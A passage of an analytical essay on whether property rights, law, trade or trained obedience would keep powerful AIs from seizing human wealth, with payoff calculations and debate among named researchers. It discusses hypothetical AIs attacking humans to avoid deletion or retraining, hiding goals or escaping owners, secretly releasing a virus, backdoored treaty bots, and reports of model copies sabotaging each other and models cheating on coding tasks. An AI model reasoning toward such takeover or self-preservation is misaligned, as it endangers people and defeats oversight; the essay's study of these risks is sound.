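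In Assadi's Alaska example, Alaskans are protected because people fear for everyone's property. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, replied that other Americans can easily imagine being in an Alaskan's position. Alaskans would also fight back to some extent, and they do useful work. None of this would necessarily be true of humans in an economy that AIs run.

Another of Assadi's examples is a man selling ice cream on a beach. Amazon is far better than he is at organising people and money, and he might not understand its corporate structures even after ten years of lessons. Still, Amazon doesn't take his stall. Assadi argues that a weaker party needs to understand only the simple parts of a legal system to benefit from it, provided both parties started out in the same system.

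That seems right, but Amazon has little use for an ice cream stall, and it operates under a government stronger than itself. We can't infer from this example how Amazon would behave if it wanted the stall's land and no government could punish it.

### How likely a collapse has to be

Assadi doesn't put his argument into numbers, but a simple calculation, which is not his, shows what it depends on. Let G be what an AI would gain by robbing humans. Let S be its stake in the property system, meaning what it would lose if the system broke down, and let p be the chance that the robbery causes a breakdown. If the robbery itself is easy and the AI doesn't care about humans, robbing pays unless

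p × S > G.

Seizing Alaska's $1 trillion and dividing it among the roughly 340 million other Americans would give each about $3,000. Someone with $300,000 of property would do better to leave Alaska alone if the seizure raised their chance of losing everything by more than one percentage point.

Suppose that all the property in the world is worth 100, of which humans own 10 and AIs own 90, and that one AI owns 9. If all the AIs robbed the humans together and divided the proceeds in proportion to what they already had, this AI would gain 1 and own 10. Suppose also that a breakdown would destroy 60% of everyone's wealth, which is within the range of the Russian losses. The AI would then lose 6 in a breakdown, so robbing the humans would raise its expected wealth only if the chance of a breakdown were below one in six, or about 17%.

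If the proceeds are divided this way, the size of the AI's holdings doesn't affect whether it would be deterred. It would be deterred if the chance of a breakdown exceeded the humans' share of all property divided by the fraction of wealth that a breakdown would destroy.

| Humans' share of all property | Chance of a breakdown needed to deter robbery |
|---|---|
| 50% | 83% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 10% | 17% |
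| 1% | 1.7% |

If humans owned more than 60%, AIs would gain by robbing them even if a breakdown were certain. *Dos Capital*, a sceptical essay about the future of human wealth, argues that AIs allowed to own capital would end up controlling all of it. That would be bad for humans, but the table suggests that there is less to gain from robbing a group that owns very little. The dangerous period would be when humans still own a lot and AIs no longer need them.

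An AI that robs the humans alone is harder to deter. It keeps all 10 and then owns 19. A breakdown would destroy 11.4 of that, so the AI holds back only if the chance of a breakdown is above 88%. Most of the damage would fall on the other AIs, which therefore have a reason to stop it. Assadi suggests that AIs might police each other to prevent this.

In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) describe how such policing could work without a central authority. Ordinary members of a society punish offenders themselves, for example by refusing to deal with them. They can do this effectively only if they agree on what deserves punishment, and an institution such as a court can settle that for them. For AIs, this would mean agreeing that robbing a human deserves punishment, but critics of Assadi think they would agree that it doesn't.

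### If there is only one AI

Everything so far assumes that there are other AIs to draw a lesson from the robbery. If one AI could do everything it needed by itself, p and S would both be zero, and any gain from robbing humans would make the robbery worthwhile, as Assadi accepts.

He thinks it's unlikely, because it would probably require AI to improve itself extremely fast. He relies on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which the key quantity is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. When AIs do the research, more efficient software also means more research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling therefore comes sooner than the last, and if it is below 1, progress slows down.

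From past data, Assadi estimates about even odds that r is above 1. But chips and training data were becoming more plentiful in those years, and during a sudden explosion there would be no time to build many more chips. He therefore puts the chance of an explosion at 5–10%. This is his personal judgement, based on estimates he calls extremely noisy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call it a hard question whether one AI will dominate, in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One AI might use an early lead to suppress its competitors, or several AIs might jointly build a successor that represents all their goals. They count any number of copies as one AI if the copies don't seriously compete.

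By that definition, a world with millions of AI systems could still contain only one AI. But copies of the same model don't always act as one. When Anthropic gave three copies incompatible instructions for the same program, the copies sabotaged each other's work.

Filan asked about cases in between, such as a single AI that pulls ahead slowly, or twenty that improve very fast at the same time. Assadi thought both were worse than gradual progress by many AIs, but better than a single AI that improves very fast.

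### If AIs can trust each other without property

Property rights let parties who don't fully trust each other work together. AIs with better ways to establish trust might not need them. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could inspect each other's minds for honesty, redesign themselves so that others could easily see they were trustworthy, or together supervise the building of a third AI to look after their joint interests. Humans couldn't join such a deal, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

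Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than people do, but not perfectly. Even rational parties can fail to agree if each has private information that it would be unwise to reveal, or if they can't bind themselves to keep their promises. Sharing source code may not help much, because neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside. A jointly built enforcer, which Assadi calls a treaty bot, could contain one party's back door, and less capable parties might be unable to find it.

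Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about humans. If humans can't check the design of a treaty bot, weaker AIs may not be able to either, and those AIs would still want ordinary property rights. So a lot depends on how much the strongest AIs need the weaker ones. Current systems are far from perfect coordination. In the shared-computing simulation by Paliskara and colleagues, a team of Opus 5 agents that could message each other did less than half as well as one agent acting for everybody.

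Filan and Assadi discussed a case in which the strongest AIs do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40% and humans do none. If the strongest AIs robbed the humans, the weaker ones might go on strike or demand higher wages to make up for the risk. Suppose the robbery brings in 10 once and the weaker AIs earn 8 a year. If they then demanded 10% more, the extra wages would cancel out the gain in about twelve years.

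Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could get rid of the weaker ones too and run more copies of themselves on the captured computers. Americans who conquered Alaska couldn't do anything like this. Assadi replied that computers are easier to destroy than land, so AIs facing robbery could wreck their own data centres and leave nothing to take. He added that if an efficient economy always needs small, cheap models for repetitive jobs, the strongest AIs would just have to replace the ones they got rid of. Both agreed that it's an open question how easy the computers would be to destroy.

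### A rule for AIs only

The AIs could also keep property rights but leave humans out. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two AIs that agree not to touch each other's things without negotiating first. The agreement doesn't require them to treat most of the Earth as belonging to humans. If one then robbed the humans, the other wouldn't see it as a thief, just as you wouldn't see a farmer as a thief for taking a hen's eggs. Simon Lermen makes the same objection in *On owning galaxies* (2026). AIs may find it worthwhile to recognise each other's property, much as countries benefit from international law, but humans wouldn't be parties to the agreement.

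This is the most serious objection to Assadi's argument because it holds even if there are many AIs and all of them need secure property. In the calculation, p is small if everyone can see that the robbers take only from humans. The first possession rule worked the same way in the California gold fields, where American miners generally respected each other's claims while driving out foreigners and Indians.

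Yudkowsky and Soares add that a system in which humans own nearly everything and AIs do the work wouldn't last. They compare it to an imaginary city where the law gives mice most of the property and requires the human residents to obey the mice, who make decisions by running across a board with options written on it. They can't say when or how that arrangement would end, but they predict that the humans would soon hold nearly all the power.

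The mice can't read the laws or sue anyone, so their city is less like Assadi's world than it first appears. A closer comparison might be a small child who inherits a company. The child can't run or defend it but usually keeps it, because courts and relatives enforce the child's rights and adults want the same protection for their own children. So someone completely unable to manage or defend property doesn't always lose it. The prediction about the mice could still be right, since AIs may feel nothing for humans comparable to what adults feel for their children.

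Filan thought the line might naturally fall between those who produce something and those who don't, so the A AIs would be safe as long as they were useful. Assadi answered that they wouldn't stay useful. They would save up property while they worked and then be in exactly the humans' position, so a rule against the unproductive would threaten anyone who expected to retire.

The same calculation can include this fear of being next. The AI that gains 1 from the robbery, and owns 10 afterwards, does better to refrain if the robbery raises its chance of later losing everything by more than ten percentage points. If it cares half as much about that later time as about the present, the threshold is twenty points.

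But an AI that could keep upgrading itself might never become obsolete. Filan noted that designers could build AIs to be easy to upgrade, whereas human brains didn't evolve to be. Assadi asked why humans, or digital copies of human brains, couldn't receive upgrades too. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think it realistic to improve humans enough to compete with superintelligent machines. Filan also suggested that AI design might eventually reach a physical limit, after which no better AI would be possible. Assadi replied that changing tastes and social conditions might still put older AIs out of work, though he called this very speculative.

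A further problem, which neither of them raised, is that an AI loses by becoming obsolete only if its replacement wants something different. A paperclip-maximising AI could hand its property to a more capable successor that also wanted paperclips, so it would not need to keep any for its own retirement.

### Why animals don't own anything

People rarely recognise animals' property rights, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention that humans did not respect those of dodos. If this is because of great differences in ability, a much stronger AI could disregard human property rights too.

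Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, gives a different reason. By her rough estimate, a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day, which is probably cheaper than paying a person. Ants could also clean the insides of pipes, look for leaks and chase away other insects. People don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it, but AIs will be able to talk to us.

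Grace concedes that AIs will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, whereas ants will always be better than people at some jobs. Once AIs reach that point, humans would be less useful to them than ants would be to us if we could talk to ants. She hopes humans will still have a number of niche uses for a while.

But her argument is about trade, which doesn't require ownership. One bargain she describes is offering ants a plate of honey to leave the house, instead of killing them. Both sides gain, but the ants have no right to the house. An AI could make humans a similar offer to leave land it wanted.

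Filan extended the comparison to animals that understand more than ants do. A pig knows in some sense that it doesn't want to die, and people kill pigs anyway. Assadi answered that animals don't respect such a rule themselves, since pigs and cattle sometimes kill people. Filan pointed out that Assadi's argument depends on whether the stronger party worries about someone stronger still, not on whether the victim follows the rule. By that logic, people should spare pigs for fear of how future AIs will treat people.

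Assadi replied that most people have never thought about being outclassed by AIs, while AIs will know from the start that better AIs are coming. That difference is real, but a small group of people have thought a great deal about being outclassed. Filan's impression was that people who work on the risks of AI are more likely than others to be vegetarian, but that most still eat meat. This is only slight evidence against Assadi, because one person's diet has almost no effect on what future AIs do, whereas an AI that robbed humans might set a precedent that others would notice.

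### Several rules could be stable

In the hawk-dove game, a rule that owners win and a rule that intruders win are equally stable. Similarly, more than one property rule can be stable when AIs that respect each other's property live alongside humans who can't fight back. Only a penalty from other AIs could then deter an AI from stealing from a human. If the other AIs ignore such thefts, a rule that protects only AIs is stable. If they reliably punish the thief by more than it gains, a rule that also protects humans is stable, however weak the humans are.

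However, the wider rule is harder to keep up. It lasts only if AIs go on punishing thefts from humans, and punishing usually leaves the punisher somewhat worse off. The narrower rule doesn't require this, so AIs that came to an economy with no established rule would probably settle on it.

Assadi's case therefore depends on the wider rule already being in place. He says his argument works only if AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to another rule. To switch, each AI would have to expect the others to switch at the same time and to the same new rule. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) treats the protection of citizens' rights as a similar coordination problem, and argues that differences among citizens make it hard for them to solve without some central help. Differences among AIs might likewise make it hard for them to agree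 to protect humans, but also to agree to rob them.

How hard it would be for AIs to agree on a new line between protected and unprotected owners depends partly on how easily they can pick out humans as a class. The line could separate humans from AIs, workers from non-workers, or AIs that can inspect each other's minds from everyone else. A weaker AI has a reason to defend the existing rule if it can't tell which line the others will choose, but not if it is sure it will be on the protected side.

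Assadi thinks that gradual integration would blur the line between humans and AIs because they would come to work in the same organisations. Seizing land registered to humans would be simple, but stripping humans of their shares in a company that AIs also partly owned would be harder. He also warns that denying AIs any property would make the line more obvious. Slave revolts have sometimes led to massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the remaining French.

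The two sides make different assumptions on four points:

| | Self-interest protects human property if | It doesn't if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | There are several of differing strength, and the strongest need the others | There is one, or a group that acts as one |
| Obsolescence | Newer AIs with other goals keep overtaking older ones | The leading AIs stay ahead or hand over to like-minded successors |
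| Entry into the economy | AIs join gradually and under existing law | A separate society of powerful AIs appears suddenly |
| Humans as a class | Other AIs would see robbing humans as a threat to themselves | Other AIs would see it as they see collecting eggs |

Assadi's argument fails if any one of his four assumptions is badly wrong. But the assumptions aren't independent. If AIs join the economy gradually, there are more likely to be several of them, and humans are likely to be harder to separate out. The table of human shares also helps his case, because once humans own only 1% of everything, an AI that saw even a 2% chance of causing a breakdown would hold back from robbing them.

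Filan worried that one robbery might set off a chain reaction. Even if no AI has a good reason to rob humans, each might have a 0.5% chance of doing it anyway, and after the first robbery the others would have less reason to hold back. At that rate, the chance that at least one AI tries is 39% with 100 AIs acting independently and 92% with 500. Assadi agreed that a chain reaction was possible, and suggested in response that AIs might police each other. So the rule has to survive occasional violations, as laws against theft do.

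### Losing property without a robbery

Assadi expects wars and revolutions to continue, and some people to lose their property in them. He puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He thinks Jefferson's plan to get most of the Indians' land through semi-coerced sales was economically rational but unjust. An AI that was careful about precedents could still treat humans similarly.

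A stronger AI might not need to pressure people to get their property. Lermen points out that a far more intelligent AI could find ways to get people to sign their property away in legally binding contracts. Other AIs would have little reason to object, since owners are free to sell. An AI majority could also vote for land taxes that humans couldn't afford. Retired AIs that own land would have a reason to oppose such a tax, but no similar reason to protect humans from bad contracts that no AI would sign.

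## Would legal rights, enforcement or training hold a stronger AI?

Assadi wants AIs to own property so that they will have a reason to defend everyone's property. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want AIs to own property, but their argument relies on trade. The 2026 *Virginia Law Review* version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* presents it as a series of games with two players, all humans and all AIs.

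### The game under present law

At present an AI system belongs to the company that made it, which may delete or retrain it at will. Salib and Goldstein expect companies to use this power, because an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement with 80% overlap. If the AI resisted, the police would help the owner. The AI can't achieve its goals if humans delete it, so it has a reason to attack them first.

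Each side can either attack, trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own aims. Salib and Goldstein assume that an attacker can seize a lot, that fighting destroys some of what could be seized, and that attacking is better than being attacked.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

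If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring. If humans don't attack, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring. AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. In hawk-dove terms, V exceeds D, so everybody fights and no ownership rule can hold. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs would give a game of chicken, which is another name for hawk-dove. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

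Threats of punishment don't help in this game, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. It is in much the same position as Grafen's desperado, an animal that fights because it will never get a territory by waiting.

A law could forbid humans to delete AIs. Suppose that it moves 1,500 from humans to AIs whenever AIs work for humans without resisting. AIs then get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting, so they obey. Humans still get 3,500 from exploiting them, which is better than the 3,000 they would get from leaving them alone. But this peace is fragile, because it would fail if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would then have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AIs obedient, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. If they left the AIs alone, the AIs would attack. AIs would also have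 reason to doubt that humans would keep a promise that required them to give up so much.

### Why trade might pay better

Salib and Goldstein therefore turn to contracts. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because the loser would have no court in which to sue. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as trading some computing power for a vaccine. An AI that makes such bargains must also be able to keep what it earns and sue anyone who damages it, so the proposal would let AIs make contracts, own property and bring claims for harm, as companies already can.

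In their example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. An attack brings up to 5,000 but ends all trade. If trade continues instead, each side has 5,001 after 1,667 exchanges.

This calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. If each exchange instead counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000, so no number of exchanges is enough for trade to win. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would in general just mean that more exchanges were needed, but this is true only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange. With one exchange a day, an AI could discount the future by up to about 20% a year, so the condition is not very demanding. With one exchange a month, the limit is about 0.7% a year. Trade therefore wins only if exchanges are very frequent or the AI is very patient, as in Muthoo's model of two unequal parties.

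Trade also has to be mutual. Mutual attack is still stable in the new game, because a side that expects an attack does better to strike than to wait. If the whole series of exchanges is worth 6,000, an AI should trade only when it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 50%. At 5,100, the limit is about 9%. Salib and Goldstein think law could help even if it changed nobody's payoffs, because granting rights would signal that humans meant to trade. Law would then work as a focal point, as in Assadi's argument.

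A known end to the trading is harder to deal with. Suppose both sides expect the AI to be able to attack without risk after 1,000 exchanges. Humans can then expect 3,000 from trade and nothing afterwards, so they do better to attack now. An AI that foresees this will try to attack first. Salib and Goldstein note that their result holds only if nobody knows in advance how many rounds there will be. They describe the temptation to attack a rival that is growing stronger as a weakness of giving AIs only a right not to be deleted, and think that trade avoids it because both sides gain. With these numbers, trade doesn't remove the temptation, because the gains come too slowly.

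### Whether AIs would want human labour

Humans could sell land and computers to AIs only once. Salib and Goldstein concede that after those sales, human safety would depend on AIs still wanting human work. They expect AIs eventually to do every job more efficiently than people, so they rely on comparative advantage, the principle that a party gains by handing over tasks that would keep it from more valuable work.

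Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer hires the accountant anyway, because doing the return herself would lose her $500 in legal fees.

An AI can copy itself, so it doesn't run short of time as the lawyer does, but it might run short of chips or energy. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If chips are scarce, it may hire people to look after its servers, and pay them in energy, rather than use chips to steer repair robots. If energy is scarce, hiring people would waste it, because the AI could do the repairs with less energy than people need for food and warmth. Salib and Goldstein accept that in that case the AI would do best to seize the power supply and let people starve.

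An AI short of chips could become short of resources that people also need, because building more chip factories takes energy, land and materials. Salib and Goldstein describe the opposite change, in which a capable AI builds fusion reactors and is then short only of chips. It is hard to say which change would happen first, or whether either would last.

A larger difficulty is that comparative advantage shows only that an AI would gain more by hiring people than by leaving them alone, not that it would gain more by hiring them than by taking what they have. Suppose a person's work is worth 2 a year to an AI after wages, and the land and energy the person uses would yield 5 a year in the AI's hands. The AI gains by hiring the person but gains more by evicting them. Something similar happened to farm horses. They could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but most farmers stopped keeping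 them because the work was no longer worth the feed and pasture.

### As the gap in strength grows

Salib and Goldstein think that rights matter only for AIs of middling power. Weaker AIs can't threaten humans. Rights wouldn't restrain an AI that was powerful enough to attack without risk and had no use for trade, and in that case, they write, "We are dead either way." They think the middle range is wide, because to attack without risk an AI would have to win before humans had time to wreck the things it wanted.

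To show why both sides might prefer peace, they suppose that a war would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side then expects 40% from a war, so any division that gives both more than that is better. The same sum for unequal sides shows how much humans could hope to keep:

| AI's chance of winning | Share of resources that war destroys | What the AI expects from war | Most that humans can keep in peace |
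|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 28% |
| 99% | 20% | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

Peace is possible in every row, because war always destroys something. But the humans' share shrinks as the AI gets stronger, and it shrinks most when the AI can also win with little destruction. If the AI still valued human work, it would have more to lose from war and humans could keep more.

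Some of Salib and Goldstein's proposals would slow this down. An emergency system that crippled advanced chip production would keep the destroyed share high, and it would hurt AIs more than people. Even an off switch that worked only sometimes would lower the AI's chance of winning. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves freely or to keep secrets from regulators. An AI might have to record how it uses computing power, and fines would depend on how far a violation had helped it become ungovernable, since there might be no harm yet to measure.

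Salib and Goldstein argue that rights are more likely to help than to hurt, because a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway. That follows from the payoffs in their first table, but not if such an AI had so little chance of winning that it preferred not to attack. Rights could then give it the time and money to become strong enough to win, a danger they recognise but think less likely.

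### Freedom for AIs with other goals

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, where Assadi works, makes a similar case in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He expects AIs with goals of their own to appear before any AI is strong enough to take over. Because their owners could shut them down at any time, these AIs would have reason to hide their goals, try to escape or ask for freedom. If the law let them own property and make contracts, they could pursue their goals openly. Barnett would still keep some controls.

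He thinks this precaution would sacrifice little, because if AIs that share human goals turn out to be easy to build, they can give their earnings to the people they care about. Guive Assadi adds a commercial reason. A company could recover the cost of training an AI only if the AI chose to hand over some of its wages, so the company would try harder to build one that wanted to.

A critic in the comments compared this to stopping burglars from sneaking around by giving them the money. The critic argued that whatever rights an AI has, if it wants something the law forbids, it will look for a secret way to get it. Barnett answered, much as Assadi does, that an AI of roughly human ability would get more of what it wants by earning money than by stealing and risking deactivation.

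The critic replied with a harder case. AIs don't fall ill, so some of them might profit from a pandemic. Suppose one could double its wealth by secretly releasing a virus, with a 40% chance of being caught. If it would lose everything when caught, its expected wealth after the gamble is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 times what it has now, so it goes ahead. It would hold back only if the chance of capture were above 50%.

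Ownership makes deterrence possible here because it gives an AI property to lose. In the 1976 model's terms, it raises D, the loss from a failed attack. But an AI that is sure to get away with an attack isn't deterred, however much it owns.

Barnett and his critic also disagreed about why people mostly behave. Barnett pointed to incentives, and to research that attributes war more to failed bargaining than to clashing values. The critic thought that most people never seriously consider elaborate crimes because they badly want to fit in, and saw no reason to expect this of AIs. The children who left a partner's food alone give the critic some support, since they had no reason to fear a fight.

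Hanson worries less than Barnett about what AIs want. In his Overcoming Bias post *Prefer Law to Values*, he argued that if robots mostly get what they want through voluntary exchange, people needn't care much what robots want. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he added that similar tastes can be a drawback. If everyone wants a view of the sea, richer neighbours may outbid your descendants for it, so your descendants are better off if those neighbours prefer mountains. He thought modest savings now and secure property rights later could keep many descendants alive.

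The philosopher David Chalmers preferred AIs whose values designers could prove would always be benign. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson said it is far easier for older generations to pay younger ones to keep particular loyalties under enforced contracts.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that an AI whose deepest wish was for you to be happy would do far more for you than one that merely traded with you. That is true, but Hanson could answer that such an AI is also harder to build. A commenter on his original post raised a more awkward objection for him, asking why designers who can make robots value obeying the law couldn't give them other values too.

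Hanson's comparison with immigration has another problem. He conceded that large numbers of immigrants in a democracy might vote to overturn the law under which the natives prosper, but AIs that held most of the power could do so without a vote.

### Who would enforce the law

Human police can protect Hanson's savers only from an AI that the police can stop. Against a stronger one, an owner might win in court and lose the property anyway, as the Cherokees did in Georgia.

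Courts may come to rely on AIs. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to make contracts, file lawsuits, and write, interpret and administer law. AI systems can already draft legislation and produce opinions like those of judges, though critics dispute how well. If this continues, other AIs could decide a dispute between a person and an AI and carry out the decision.

Law could still protect people. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever someone is trying to dominate, so that "the super-strong awaits to crush the strong." Even a weak owner is protected as long as most of the power stays on the side of the law. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority first, and each one they approach may report them.

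This gives more protection when power is spread more widely. Suppose that each AI approached has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, independently of the others. Among a hundred equal AIs, the plotter needs fifty others, and the chance that none of them reports it is about 8%. If three AIs hold most of the power between them, the plotter needs only two others, and the chance is about 90%. If the hundred AIs were copies of one model and all gave the same answer, the chance would be 95%.

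These calculations leave out compassion, and the essay considers whether human law would work without it. Criminals and hated minorities are a fair test, because few people would mind robbing them. The essay's tentative answer is that such groups usually fare much better under the law than they would without the law. The foreigners and Indians of the California gold fields were an exception.

Distance also weakens enforcement. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers a future in which settlers spread through space. If some settlers conquered a galaxy that others already occupied, neighbouring galaxies might not learn of it for millions of years, too late for a central state to punish anyone. The paper proposes local surveillance by superintelligent AI. This enforcer would itself be a very powerful AI that humans could not correct, so owners would be safe only if its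 makers had trained it to want to protect them.

### Respect that developers train in

An AI that wanted to obey the law wouldn't need the threat of punishment to do so. In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers should build AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for would benefit. They took the idea from the law on human agents, under which employees have to obey the law whatever their employer says, partly so that employers can't profit by having others do harm for them. Salib and Goldstein contrast this inner motivation with their own plan, in which AIs behave well because they could lose money or freedom.

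The difference between obeying the law to avoid fines and wanting to obey it matters most when one side is much stronger. Fines stop working on an AI that nobody can fine, but greater strength would not by itself remove a wish to obey the law.

A law-abiding AI would protect owners only as well as the law does. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Kolt and colleagues, warns that existing laws were written for people. Large numbers of capable agents might learn to get around rules against manipulating financial markets, and many laws depend on intent, which is hard to apply to a machine. Theft, for example, usually requires an intention to deprive the owner. A law-abiding AI would also accept a lawful change in the rules, such as the constitutional amendment that ended payments to India's former princes. If AIs help write the law, as Kolt expects, they could help make such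 changes.

Simon Lermen and the blogger Scott Alexander argued in January 2026 about whether trained obedience could preserve ownership. In *On owning galaxies*, Lermen criticised people who expect shares in OpenAI to buy them moons and galaxies. He described property rights as entries in government databases that depend on somebody's power. He argued that an AI able to keep the universe for itself would not hand it to the less capable species that built it.

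Alexander replied that property rights might survive, as one possibility among many. Companies train their models to follow a written document, which OpenAI calls its Model Spec. Alexander expected companies to keep using such documents to instruct models to serve users well and obey national law, as one would instruct "a good remote worker". He also thought there would be little time to replace this approach before AIs became superintelligent. If an AI followed its rules as the company intended, existing laws would still apply, and money could keep its value.

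One objection was that current models cheat at programming tasks, which suggests that they haven't internalised the rules. Alexander agreed that no existing alignment method fully generalises, but argued that if humanity survives, it will have found one that does. He saw no reason why training on written rules was less likely than anything else to be that method. Another commenter thought that models cheat mainly because training rewards it in those tasks, and that they otherwise generally follow the written rules.

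A longer reply in the comments argued that the document suits chatbots. It deals mostly with requests a model should refuse, and says little about how an AI should behave if it could take over. It also tells models not to act as enforcers of law or morality. This is a problem for owners, because an AI that obeyed this rule wouldn't steal, but it wouldn't stop another AI from stealing either. The arguments for law among AIs depend on most of the powerful ones stopping theft.

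The commenters also disagreed about who would control the document. Alexander doubted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, could secretly rewrite it for personal benefit, because earlier alignment staff had criticised Altman in public, quit and founded competitors. A critic found it more plausible that a whole company would make the AI serve its own interests.

Lermen and Alexander both expect people to be left with nothing if AIs end up badly misaligned, but they differ over what a well-aligned AI would do. Lermen saw no reason why an AI that truly cared about humanity would preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived. Alexander thought that kind of alignment was possible but very hard, and not what companies are working on. So training an AI to care about people could lead to quite different results from training it to respect ownership, and only the second would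 protect a large fortune.

Current systems offer limited reassurance. In tests by Paliskara and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 never cancelled another researcher's job, but the agents in those tests never had anything close to a chance to take everything.

### Keeping the title and losing control

Humans could also keep legal title to all their property and still lose control. Jan Kulveit and colleagues call one version of this gradual disempowerment, and it would not require any AI to rebel. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AIs take over those roles, Kulveit and colleagues argue, institutions would have less reason to serve people, and people would have less power to correct them. In January 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued more narrowly that owning capital would not protect humans from this.

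A woman who owns 1% of a company that AIs run would read reports and vote on proposals written by AIs, probably with an AI to advise her. If the managers issued themselves new shares equal to 3% of the total each year, her stake would fall below half a per cent within 25 years, even though she kept all her shares. A tax could shrink her holdings more openly. *Dos Capital* treats heavy taxes on wealth as the nice way of not respecting private property.

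Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, think this outlook may be too fatalistic. Almost every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. If one rich citizen cheats on taxes, the taxes others pay fund the legal system that makes that citizen contribute. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would prevent such an arrangement from lasting indefinitely.

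But the elderly can vote, and most workers expect to be old one day. The example shows that people will support those who can't work, but it is weaker evidence about AIs, which will not expect to become human.

Trammell and Ho also see why people might want a stronger guarantee, and they rank proposals by how much control each gives citizens:

- With a **universal basic income**, people receive cash and can only vote for the politicians who set it.
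- With a **sovereign wealth fund**, the state owns shares in companies and can use its votes as a shareholder.
- With **universal basic capital**, citizens own the shares themselves.
- With **kill switches** as well, each citizen could shut down or even destroy some particular equipment.

They admit that the last idea might sound cartoonish and could be dangerous if done badly, but it would let people withdraw machines from work as strikers withdraw labour. In the contest models, the switch gives a weak owner a way to hurt a taker that is certain to win. It would deter a stronger AI only if the AI couldn't disable it first. The owner would also have to be willing to destroy their own income, which is the same difficulty Berger and De Silva found with threats to fight back.

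Hanson's retirees suggest another answer, that people might not need control. If humans' share of all income fell from 100% to 1% while the economy grew a thousandfold, they would have ten times as much income as before. That would buy them plenty of anything AIs could make more of. But land, like the sea views in Hanson's example, is limited. If everyone spent the same fraction of their income on it, people with 1% of the income could rent about 1% of the land, however large the economy became.
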